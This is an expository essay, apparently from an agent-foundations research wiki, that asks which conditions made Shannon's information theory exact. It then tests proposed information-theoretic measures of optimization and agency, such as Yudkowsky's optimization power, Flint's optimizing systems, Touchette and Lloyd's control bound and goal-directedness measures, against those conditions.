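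According to Varshney, engineers developed coding, modulation and compression with little influence from mathematicians until the 1920s, when Nyquist, Hartley and others began to make the subject mathematical. Shannon took Wiener's course on Fourier analysis at MIT. He also read Wiener's wartime report on prediction and filtering, which treated signals as random processes, and acknowledged a heavy debt to it.

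Cryptography may have helped too. Shannon wrote a classified report on it in 1945, and Golomb (2002) suggests that thinking about the set of all possible keys perhaps led him to his breakthrough in communication. Shannon himself recalled working on communication for two or three years, starting from Hartley's paper, before he turned to secrecy systems. He saw concealing information and transmitting it as very similar subjects.

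The engineering had also changed. Shannon's paper begins with new methods of modulation that trade bandwidth against signal strength, among them pulse-code modulation, which measures a voltage at regular intervals, rounds it and sends the result as binary digits. If the sender transmits one of 128 voltages directly, the receiver has to tell 128 levels apart. If the sender uses seven binary digits instead, the receiver only has to tell two levels apart, so it can tolerate much more noise, but the line has to carry seven times as many pulses. Once engineers could make this trade, it was natural to ask what the best possible trade was.

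The mathematics alone doesn't explain why information theory appeared only in 1948. Shannon needed recent results on random processes to handle sources as complicated as English, but for independent symbols his arguments need little more than logarithms, counting and the law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli had proved by 1713. The tools for this simplest case were therefore available throughout the century that telegraph companies had been sending coded messages, but nobody had asked the question Shannon used them to answer.

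### Who else was close

In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* (2024), Wentworth asked readers of the forum LessWrong for discoveries that nobody else had been close to making. He argued that researchers who want to make a difference should study these, because someone else would soon have made any other discovery. Shannon's theory was first on his own list. The closest earlier work he knew of, notably Nyquist's, was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas, and he thought nobody had come significantly closer in between.

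*On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (Rioul and Magossi, 2014) identifies other people who found a formula like Shannon's for the capacity of a line with random noise around the same time. Shannon's formula gives the capacity as ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per sample, where S is the signal power and N is the noise power. The French engineer Jacques Laplume published a version in April 1948, three months before the first part of Shannon's paper. Stanford Goldman followed in May and C. W. Earp in June, though Earp claimed to have written his paper in October 1946. William Tuller defended a thesis containing another version in June, and André Clavier published one in December. Wiener's appeared the same year in his book *Cybernetics*. Shannon also credited an H. Sullivan, without giving a reference. Carmin.tv's *Shannon 100*, which summarizes a talk by Rioul, puts the number of other authors at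 seven or more.

All the versions that Rioul and Magossi could examine, except Wiener's, came from counting levels. Suppose a signal must stay between −A and A volts and the receiver can read a voltage to within ±Δ volts. The sender can use 1 + A/Δ voltages, spaced 2Δ apart, so each sample carries log₂(1 + A/Δ) bits. With A = 3 and Δ = 1, the voltages are −3, −1, 1 and 3, which gives 2 bits. Textbooks call this Hartley's rule, although Hartley's paper mentions neither noise nor a limit on the voltage.

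Rioul and Magossi prove that the rule, which looks like a crude version of Shannon's formula, gives the exact capacity when the noise always falls between −Δ and Δ, with every value equally likely. Shannon's formula then gives the same result. In the example, the average power is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for the four voltages and 1/3 for the noise, so the formula gives ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits.

On a real line, the noise usually has no such sharp limit. Tuller instead used its typical size, the square root of its average power. He assumed that a receiver always recognizes a change in the signal of this size and never recognizes a smaller one. But if the noise follows the bell-shaped distribution that Shannon assumed, and the levels are spaced this far apart, a receiver that picks the level nearest to what it received misreads all but the top and bottom levels about 62% of the time. Counting the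 levels therefore doesn't give the rate at which the line can carry information reliably. Tuller's formula still nearly agrees with Shannon's when the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, giving 5.03 bits per sample compared with 4.98. But when the signal has only a hundredth of the noise's power, Tuller's formula gives 0.14 bits, about 19 times the most that any code can reliably achieve. An engineer designing a link to a distant spacecraft would have noticed the difference, though one working on telephone lines might never have.

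Wiener came closer. He assumed the same random noise as Shannon, used entropy, and calculated how much knowing the received signal reduces uncertainty about the transmitted one. This gave him Shannon's formula. But Rioul points out that Wiener's writings contain no precise communication problem. Wiener said he was motivated by noise in electrical filters, while Shannon was motivated by coding. Wiener was at least Shannon's equal as a mathematician and had the same formula in the same year, so the comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as history provides. Without a communication problem to solve, he had no reason to ask whether a code could reach the rate his formula gave.

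Rioul and Magossi list what was new in Shannon's work, including the separation of source, channel and destination, codes in high-dimensional spaces, and the use of digital signals to make errors as rare as desired. They also quote Robert McEliece, who wrote a standard textbook on the theory and did not think the time was right for it, and Lars Lundheim, who called the capacity formula "a scientific concept whose time had come". They can both be right, because McEliece was writing about the theory as a whole and Lundheim about the formula.

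Someone who replied to Wentworth doubted that history can show how far behind the rivals were, because the field may have been "ripe and ready" and competitors may not have had time to publish before Shannon did. There is a little evidence against this. Tuller knew from the spring of 1946 that Shannon was working on the subject, continued on his own until late 1947, and still ended up counting levels. Clavier spoke at the same engineers' meeting as Shannon in November 1947 and published a level-counting argument a year later. Neither seems to have been on the way to a coding theorem, though this doesn't show how soon somebody else would have found one after 1948. Error-correcting codes would probably have come anyway, since Richard Hamming devised his to deal with faults in a computer and did not need Shannon's theorem, but engineers would not have known how much better codes could become.

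Preparation therefore explains the formula better than it explains the theorems. For anyone using Shannon as a model, this means that several researchers can independently arrive at the same expression and still lack the result that made his version last. Agreement on a formula for agency would be encouraging, but it would be roughly what engineers already had in 1948 without Shannon's work.

### One number for long messages

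Entropy and capacity are single numbers because nearly all long messages from a source, and nearly all long stretches of noise, have almost the same statistics. Some sources lack this regularity, such as a machine that tosses a coin once and then, depending on the result, either sends zeros forever or sends a fresh random binary digit each time. Its entropy averages half a bit per digit, but a long string of zeros needs almost no bits per digit and a long random string needs a full bit per digit. A line built for the average would be far too large if the machine sent zeros and half the necessary size if it sent random digits, so the average, though correct, is little help to an engineer deciding what to build.

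Short messages cause a similar problem even when the source and the noise are well behaved. For the line that flips 11% of its digits, the capacity of half a bit per digit holds only in the limit of long blocks. The table gives a standard approximation of the best rate any code can reach at each block length.

| Digits in a block | Best rate with one block in 1,000 wrong | Best rate with one block in a million wrong |
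|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the line has no single capacity, only a rate for each block length and error tolerance. This applies to a control system that has to react within a few milliseconds. Shannon's definition is simple partly because telephone and telegraph companies send so many symbols that the limit is close to what their customers experience. A theory about something that happens only a few times could have all the other advantages and still not reduce to one number.

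### Bounds that meet

Most communication networks lack matching bounds, although they meet the other conditions about as well as a single line does. The engineers' task is just as clear, the meaning of the messages is just as irrelevant, the mathematics is the same, and the blocks can be arbitrarily long. Yet theorists have not closed the gap between the bounds for the general relay channel in more than fifty years, so the other five conditions together are not enough to produce an exact answer.

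A different failure occurs in algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed separately in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have complexity close to a million bits. The definition applies to a single string and requires no probabilities.

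A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Putting a translator in front of a program lets it run in another language, so the string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator. If that length is 100,000 bits, the choice of language changes the complexity of a billion-bit file by at most 0.01% of the file's length. For a 500-bit sentence, the complexity means almost nothing, because some language has a very short command that prints that sentence. For long strings, Kolmogorov complexity also agrees with Shannon's measure. If a program can calculate the probabilities of a source of independent symbols, the complexity per symbol of the source's long outputs almost always approaches the source's entropy.

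The more serious limitation is that no program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, so it would be a short description of a string that supposedly has none, which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that a given set of axioms, if it proves only truths about complexity, can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain fixed size. People can show that a file is simple by finding a short program for it, but if that program is longer than the fixed size, they can't prove that no shorter one exists. Although the definition has a fixed criterion and mathematics that Turing had prepared, it lacks half of what made entropy useful to engineers,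 because they can't know how much further a file could be compressed.

These cases and some from earlier work differ in what is missing and in what researchers got without it:

| Case | What is missing | What researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's measure of information | Fixed success criterion | The right formula, without a coding theorem |
| Semantic information | Fixed success criterion | Rival measures that they compare by intuition |
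| Codes with short blocks | Large-number regularity | A separate best rate for each length and tolerance |
| Relay channels | Matching bounds | An upper and a lower limit with a gap between them |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Matching bounds that people can calculate | A general definition that they can estimate only from above |

Work that lacked some of these conditions was still useful. Engineers build networks without knowing their exact capacity, and mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity to define what it means for a single string to be random. But these cases lack an exact answer like Shannon's, from which engineers can tell when to stop looking for a better code.

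Matching bounds are an awkward explanation for Shannon's success, because they are as much a part of it as a cause. Nobody could have checked in 1940 whether the bounds for a noisy line would match, since Shannon had yet to discover that they do. Someone choosing a research topic can find out beforehand whether the task is clear and the mathematics is ready, and perhaps whether large numbers are likely to help. But it usually takes years of work to learn whether the bounds meet, and the history of relay channels shows that a promising start doesn't guarantee that they will.

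### Bell Laboratories and cheap tests

Bell Laboratories gave Shannon colleagues who knew the problem well. Nyquist and Hartley had worked there. In the 1920s another Bell researcher, John Johnson, had measured the random electrical noise that arises in any conductor, and Nyquist had then explained it, so Shannon's model of noise described something people had already measured. The laboratory also helped the theory spread. In 1948, Shannon published a simple paper on pulse-code modulation with his colleagues Bernard Oliver and John Pierce. Rioul and Magossi quote Gallager's opinion that it probably had more effect on engineering practice at the time than Shannon's main paper.

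Others had similar advantages, so being close to the problem was not enough. Laplume worked for a Thomson-Houston company in France and Clavier for a subsidiary of ITT, the international telephone company, and neither got beyond counting levels. There is also little evidence that tests shaped the theory itself. Rioul notes that Shannon published nothing on the subject between 1939 and 1948 apart from the classified report on cryptography, and Shannon proved his theorems on paper. His employer seems to have given him a well-understood problem and years to think about it.

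Tests mattered more once the theory existed. Anyone who doubts a new code can simulate it and count the errors, which is how other laboratories confirmed turbo codes within a year. A claimed capacity formula can be refuted without any equipment, as Ponniah's was when Shiu found a counterexample within the month. Such tests take little effort because the task is fixed and the model of the line is exact, so this condition depends heavily on the fixed success criterion. Equipment would not have helped anyone test Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of semantic information, because there was no agreed result to check it against.

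### Working without experiments

Altair has no test of this kind yet, and he thinks his work doesn't need experiments at this stage. He argues in *Agent foundations* that in most sciences people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas with AI they already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know which phenomena will follow. He believes the answers to his questions follow from what people already know, just as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms and definitions. Chemistry was different, because everyday experience is compatible with many theories of matter. His model is the theory of computation, which he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out, if they had needed to, without knowing anything about transistors. He adds that theorists understood much of quantum computing before anyone had built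 a quantum computer.

A commenter on the essay replied that Altair can experiment on human beings and current AI models. If his theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which Soares himself expects to be a tangle of makeshift parts with no clearly separate goal. Altair answered that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to work out applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. He told another critic, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wants testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that current models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

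A more sympathetic reader accepted the theory of computation as one possible precedent but suggested the study of complex systems as another. Biologists measured the metabolic rates of animals and found that they rise more slowly than weight, in a regular pattern known as Kleiber's law. Theorists later derived the pattern from the way bodies distribute resources. They could explain it because somebody had noticed it first. If agency is like this, thinking harder about what people already know will miss regularities that nobody has observed yet.

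Altair's first critic also objected to the choice of precedents, arguing that people like to retell the few cases in which elegant mathematics turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. The critic thought computation might be almost unique in how neatly it can be formalized, and in support quoted a comment by Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company, on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai's 2023 essay about the study of how philosophy works. Leahy doubted that there is a single correct way to do philosophy, but allowed that there might be "something deep and universal to be found", as there had been with computation. He did not call computation a rare case; the critic inferred that. Leahy does share the critic's wider worry, writing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality.

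In the main reply to the selection objection, the commenter aysja argued that many basic concepts came from philosophical and mathematical thinking, citing Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity, Turing machines and information theory among other examples. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, so the bias also affects empirical work, and that a low success rate doesn't settle the matter because the few successes account for a large share of all scientific progress. The critic answered that forgotten experiments show the method is working, since observation has ruled the ideas out. A theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment can't find out that a theory is the wrong one, and can go on proving theorems about it indefinitely.

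Shannon's history only partly supports the critic. He worked for about nine years with almost nothing in print and without experiments of the usual kind, and Altair had spent a little over three when he wrote his essay. A theorist can also expose a mistake with pencil and paper, for example by proving that a quantity claimed to be a channel's capacity is not. This was possible because Shannon was working on a question whose answer did not depend on his definitions. A theorem about agents that only spells out what is already in the definition of an agent can't be proved wrong in this way, so the critic's complaint applies to it in full. Even a correct coding theorem would have been of little use if real noise had been nothing like Shannon's model, and only measurement could establish that it was similar.

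Aysja's arithmetic about rare successes is right. A project with a one in a hundred chance of success is worth funding if success would be worth more than a hundred times the cost. But the selection objection is that we don't know the odds, because nobody has counted the attempts to make vague notions exact. The true chance could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Success would also be worth much less if it came after dangerous AI. We can't estimate the odds from the six conditions, but we can use them to compare a particular notion with those in and around information theory that became fully exact, partly exact or not exact at all.

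## Optimization measured in bits

Optimization is a natural notion to test first because people already measure it in bits, but it has no settled definition. *Defining optimization*, another article on Dovetail's wiki, reports that people tend to think they can recognize an optimizing system but have found it hard to say what makes it one.

### The size of the target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, proposed to measure optimization by how small a target the optimizer hits. One ranks all possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one reached, and divides by the total number. The optimization power is then

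OP = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

A panel of ten switches, each up or down, has 1,024 possible settings. If the goal is to have as many switches up as possible, only one setting is best, and reaching it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization. If nine switches are up, 11 settings are at least as good, so the score is log₂(1,024/11) ≈ 6.5 bits. Five switches up, the most common result of setting them at random, scores only 0.7 bits.

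The score depends on the ranking. For someone who cares only about the first switch, half of all settings are as good as possible, so the same panel with all ten switches up scores only one bit. The score also depends on a baseline, since counting settings treats them all as equally likely. If vibration in the building leaves each switch up 90% of the time, all ten will be up 35% of the time without anyone's help, and the score for someone who wants all ten up falls from 10 bits to 1.5.

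In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel begin by asking whether optimization could have a theory like Shannon's. They make the baseline explicit by assuming a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimization power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so two bits means that this probability was one in four. When an action's results are uncertain, they average the score over its possible outcomes.

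These measures do not specify where the default distribution comes from, and a commenter argued that finding it is the entire problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but the measure reflects this only if whoever sets the default probabilities already knows it. Another commenter objected that someone who understood a machine completely would expect its results, so the machine would no longer count as an optimizer. A defender answered that the default describes what one would expect with no optimizer present, however well one understands the machine. This works for a machine that someone can switch off, but it is much less clear what to expect of a forest without natural selection.

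The measure also leaves out effort. One commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but their scores differ enormously. In 2008, a reader had similarly objected to Yudkowsky that the highest peak in a range is harder to find than the top of a lone hill, even if both are equally small targets. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring outcomes, not how hard they are to reach with a particular search method.

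Yudkowsky also wrote that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer, but a reader showed that this doesn't always follow. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### How much better, and not only how rare

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Intuitively, the second best of three outcomes should score higher if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore tried to use a utility function, a numerical scale on which an agent's choices can be described as maximizing expected value. This scale has no natural zero or unit, so a good measure of optimization should not change when someone adds a constant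 to every utility or doubles them all.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility relative to the worst outcome and calculating the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 5 and 10, the best one provides 10/15 of the total, which gives a score of 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible catastrophe worth −1,000 changes the share to 1,010/3,015 and raises the score to 1.58 bits, although the possible outcomes are the same. They rejected the measure because it is sensitive to such additions. They wrote that the catastrophe would make the score arbitrarily low, but by their own description of the measure, it raises the score to about what a plain ranking of the three outcomes gives.

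Wentworth had linked utility to bits differently. He assigned each outcome a probability that grows exponentially with its utility, and showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the outcome's average description length in a code designed for those probabilities. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel worked out that the bits an action saves are just the units of utility it gains. Doubling every utility doubles the bits, so the bit count adds no information about optimization beyond the utilities themselves. Their essay ends without settling on a measure.

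Suppose a measure of optimization must vary continuously, not depend on the zero and unit of the utility scale, equal zero when expected utility stays at its default level, rise whenever expected utility rises, and be an average over outcomes, as entropy is. Every measure that meets these requirements is just expected utility with some rule for choosing the zero and the unit. The requirements therefore don't produce a new quantity, whereas Shannon's three axioms led to one that engineers had not been using.

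Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, suggested dropping the averaging. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default distribution that would make expected utility as high as the agent made it, so an agent gets no credit for changes that don't raise expected utility. The result depends on how the change is measured. With the version of relative entropy originally used, turning a fair coin toss into a certain win counts as infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives one bit.

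### Many starting points, few destinations

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. The definition doesn't require a ranking of outcomes or knowledge of what an agent wants, because the target is wherever the system reliably ends up.

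A ball in a valley meets the definition of an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is pushed along the way. But it is a weak optimizing system, because a low fence would stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over fences lets the system cope with many more disturbances, though it also makes the system fragile in a new way, since one wrong digit in the robot's memory may disable it.

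A bottle of water with its cap on is not an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, had used bottle caps as a counterexample to earlier definitions. A cap keeps the water molecules in a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so anyone who looks only at how improbable the arrangement is might call the cap an optimizer. In Flint's terms, the starting configurations, those with the water inside, are also the target configurations, so the system doesn't move towards a smaller set, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

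Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. The chamber tends to end up containing a house. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, so this is an optimizing system, and a much more robust one than the ball. But it can't recover from a disturbance that kills the builders, which leaves only a heap of materials.

These verdicts match most people's intuitions except perhaps for the ball, which Flint deliberately accepts. Dovetail likewise treats agents as a special kind of optimization process, one that, unlike the ball, is "trying" to bring about a change. Flint suggests one way to tell the two apart, which is that a few small changes to a robot's memory could make it move the ball to a different place, whereas no small change to the valley would make the ball end up somewhere else.

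Flint's definition still needs a baseline, because whether one set of configurations is smaller than another depends on how we count them. This matters even for the ball. Friction turns its energy into heat, which spreads among the molecules of the ground and the air. In a closed system, the laws of physics never merge two different microscopic states into one, so a full description of every molecule would show as many final states as initial ones. The target is small only in a description that leaves out the heat. Yudkowsky had made the same observation about his own measure, writing that optimization is possible only because our preferences divide the world into variables we care about and others, such as waste heat, into which we can dump disorder. Flint removed the ranking from the definition, but the choice of what to describe plays a similar role.

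Flint's definition suggests a way to measure how strongly a system optimizes, though he doesn't give one himself. If 1,024 equally likely starting states all lead to the same final state, the system's entropy falls by ten bits, the same figure as for the panel with every switch up.

### What feedback is worth

Control engineers had already proved a theorem about such falls in entropy. In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, two researchers at MIT, compared two ways of controlling a system (*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*). An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system's state, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures the state and reacts to it, like a thermostat. If X is the initial state and C is the controller's action, then

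ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that the closed-loop controller achieves, ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between state and action. Each bit of information that the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their smallest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. A controller that can't measure the state can't reduce this entropy, because the two states remain equally likely whether it flips the state or not. A controller that can measure the state flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the system always ends in state 0. It gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong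 11% of the time, it gathers half a bit, by the same calculation as for Shannon's noisy line. The system then ends in state 0 89% of the time, which leaves half a bit of entropy, so the controller has again removed as many bits as it gathered.

The theorem can be proved by looking at one action at a time:

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions, it does the same thing as an open-loop controller that always takes action c.
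2. The only difference is in the starting states, because the controller chose c after seeing something. Their entropy on these occasions is H(X|C = c), and the action can reduce it by at most ΔH_open.
3. Averaged over all actions, the final entropy given the action is at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open.
4. The final entropy can only be higher for someone who doesn't know which action the controller took. The total reduction is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

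In the second step, the remaining starting states can have almost any distribution. ΔH_open must therefore be the largest reduction an open-loop controller could achieve from any starting distribution, not just from the system's actual one.

An observer can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer that a controller is using information. Suppose the system is a string of five random binary digits and the controller enters a guess. If the guess is right, the string becomes 00000, and otherwise it stays the same. A controller that guesses blindly can remove at most one bit of entropy, whatever the starting distribution. A controller that sees the first four digits and guesses the last one reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer who knows only these figures can conclude that this controller has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. It actually has four bits, so a controller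 can fall far short of the theorem's limit.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. If every available action doubles the range of possible states at each step, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. In the ideal case, one bit is also enough. The controller learns which half of the range contains the state and steers that half back to the target, where it doubles to its former width.

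*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the inequality one of the most relevant results on its subject. The paper states it without the open-loop term, which is correct only if no controller can lower the system's entropy without observing the system.

### How much one observed bit can unlock

In 2023, Wentworth asked a similar question about optimization in general: whether observing N more bits allows at most N more bits of optimization. There is no such limit. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), the blogger dr s answers that one bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization.

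Observing a single bit can add hundreds of bits of optimization. Suppose a panel of 1,000 switches, set at random, is locked in a cabinet whose code is one binary digit chosen by a coin toss. A controller has one attempt to enter the code. If it enters the right digit, it can set every switch as it likes. Otherwise, the switches stay as they are. If only the setting with all the switches up counts as a success, a success scores 1,000 bits by Yudkowsky's measure and a failure scores zero. A controller that has to guess the code averages 500 bits, while one that has seen it always gets 1,000. Seeing the digit therefore adds 500 bits on average, and it would add more with a larger panel.

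This example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, although it looks like a counterexample to that too. The code and the switches together have an entropy of 1,001 bits. A controller that knows the code removes 1,000 of them, and one that guesses removes 500. But the theorem compares the controller with the best open-loop result from any starting distribution. If the code were always 0, a controller that always entered 0 would remove 1,000 bits without looking. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of 1,001 bits, which is more than the informed controller achieves. The inequality would be false if it compared the two controllers from the same starting distribution, which would be a more natural comparison.

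Comparing with the luckiest start is a bigger problem when expected utility replaces entropy. A blind controller that starts in the best possible state and takes the best possible action already does as well as any controller can. The limit still holds, but it is useless, because no controller could exceed it even without the information term.

A 2026 extension of the theorem measures how far the results are from a desired distribution. For a fairer comparison, it compares the controller with the best one that faces the same situation without its information. Suppose it rains half the time, and someone wants to go outside with an umbrella only when it rains. A person who can't see the weather can do no better than toss a coin. Someone who succeeds 99% of the time is much closer to the goal, and the extended theorem implies that this person had some information about the weather. Touchette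 and Lloyd's theorem does not imply this, because it measures success by entropy, and a person who always stays at home gets a perfectly predictable result without looking outside. The extended theorem needs a correction term that the proof can't remove entirely, so the relation between information and improvement is no longer exactly one bit for one bit.

For a goal that is either met or missed, the exchange rate is exact if one counts −log₂ of the chance of success. Someone who can't see k binary digits can always guess them and act as if the guess were an observation. The guess is right once in 2^k times, so seeing the digits can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^k, which is worth k bits. On the locked panel, seeing the code raises the chance of success from one half to certainty, which is worth one bit instead of 500. The answer to Wentworth's question therefore depends on which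 measure of optimization is used.

### Optimization and the six conditions

Most of the mathematics these definitions need already exists in probability, control theory and the study of dynamical systems, and the definitions rely heavily on Shannon's own quantities. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd treat a controller as a channel that turns an initial state into a target state, much as a communication channel turns an input into an output.

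Optimization has no fixed success criterion, though, so someone has to supply the ranking or the goal, as well as the baseline. Entropy also needs an input, the probabilities of the source, but engineers can estimate those by counting letters. The baseline for optimization is how the world would have turned out without the optimizer, and often nobody can observe that. People also disagree about which details are safe to leave out, as the dispute about effort shows.

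Drawing at random from the baseline takes 2^OP tries on average to reach an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, or 1,024 tries for ten bits. This gives Yudkowsky's measure a modest operational meaning, but the result follows directly from the definition of probability and doesn't limit how well methods other than random search could do, whereas Shannon's limits apply to every possible code.

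Averaging over many repetitions helps only with some kinds of optimization. A thermostat makes thousands of similar corrections, so its average performance is informative. But a house gets built once, and many of the outcomes people care about most also happen only once. Testing is easy with small models, and one of a lock with a one-digit code was enough to refute a general conjecture. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate the exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems. He presents the exact measure as a standard for judging cruder methods.

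Touchette and Lloyd's theorem comes closest to a coding theorem. It sets a limit on every controller, and the limit is mutual information, the same quantity that Shannon maximized to define capacity. But Shannon also proved that for each channel some code gets as close to the limit as desired, whereas for many systems no controller comes near Touchette and Lloyd's limit. The theorem also doesn't take the controller's goal into account. A system that reliably keeps a house at 0 degrees lowers the entropy of the house's temperature as much as one that keeps it at 20 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that limiting entropy is only a prerequisite for control.

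In 2004, Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter studied a narrower problem than optimization in general. They asked how much information a controller needs to stabilize a linear system, in which deviations from the target grow by fixed factors. If a deviation doubles every second, the controller can keep it within bounds if it receives more than one bit a second, but not if it receives less. Here the engineers had agreed beforehand that success meant keeping deviations within bounds.

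## Definitions and measures of agency

A thermostat steers a room towards a chosen temperature, so it optimizes in a weak sense, but most people hesitate to call it an agent. A definition of agency therefore has to specify what an agent does beyond steering. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions, which differ on whether a thermostat is an agent.

### Goals that help with prediction

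The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than the idea that it wants to reach the ground. But to predict a chess computer's next move, asking which move would help it win works much better than tracing its circuits.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour. An observer considers explanations that treat the system as a device and explanations that treat it as an agent. A device follows a rule for reacting to each input, while an agent usually picks the actions that best serve some goal. The observer gives each kind of explanation a starting probability of one half. If D is the average probability that the device explanations gave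 to the observed actions, and A is the average for the agent explanations, the probability that the system is an agent is A/(A + D).

One experiment used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its path could be explained as that of a device, which chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, or that of an agent, which wants to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one in favour of an agent. Even when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, the odds were about 100,000 to one in favour of an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach.

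The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. A device explained this path better when agents were assumed never to change their goal, but an agent explained it far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes.

The thermostat is a borderline case, as it is for Dennett. "Turn on the heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions, so neither has a clear advantage. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead is purely reactive, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

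This approach limits how much evidence for agency there can be if the observer allows every computable rule as a device and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs plan towards a goal, so any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a general planning program. However long someone watches, the agent explanation can therefore never beat the device explanation by more than the length of that planning program in bits. The same kind of constant makes Kolmogorov complexity nearly independent of the programming language. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs for the time they take to run, but then everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agents' planning. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a further penalty on agents, whose size is a choice that affects borderline verdicts.

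MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how goal-directed a system is and don't sort systems into two classes. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a clumsy pursuer of the goal to a perfect one.
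3. Take the prediction that fits the system's actual behaviour best, and subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction, an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, beats random guessing by 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms they use. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores one bit, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. Rescaling the utility function, which was a serious problem for some of the measures of optimization, doesn't change the score. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect.

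A thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is too cold and off whenever it is too warm scores a full bit per decision on this measure, like the perfect mouse. But a heater that is stuck on also scores a full bit per decision if the candidate goal is to make the room as hot as possible. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because the score depends only on how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

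MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which variables the goal is about. With a flexible enough choice of goals, any system that follows a fixed rule is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would be pointless to test whether a language model is directed towards the text it writes. If the observer doesn't measure what the system is really pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with their definition, and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

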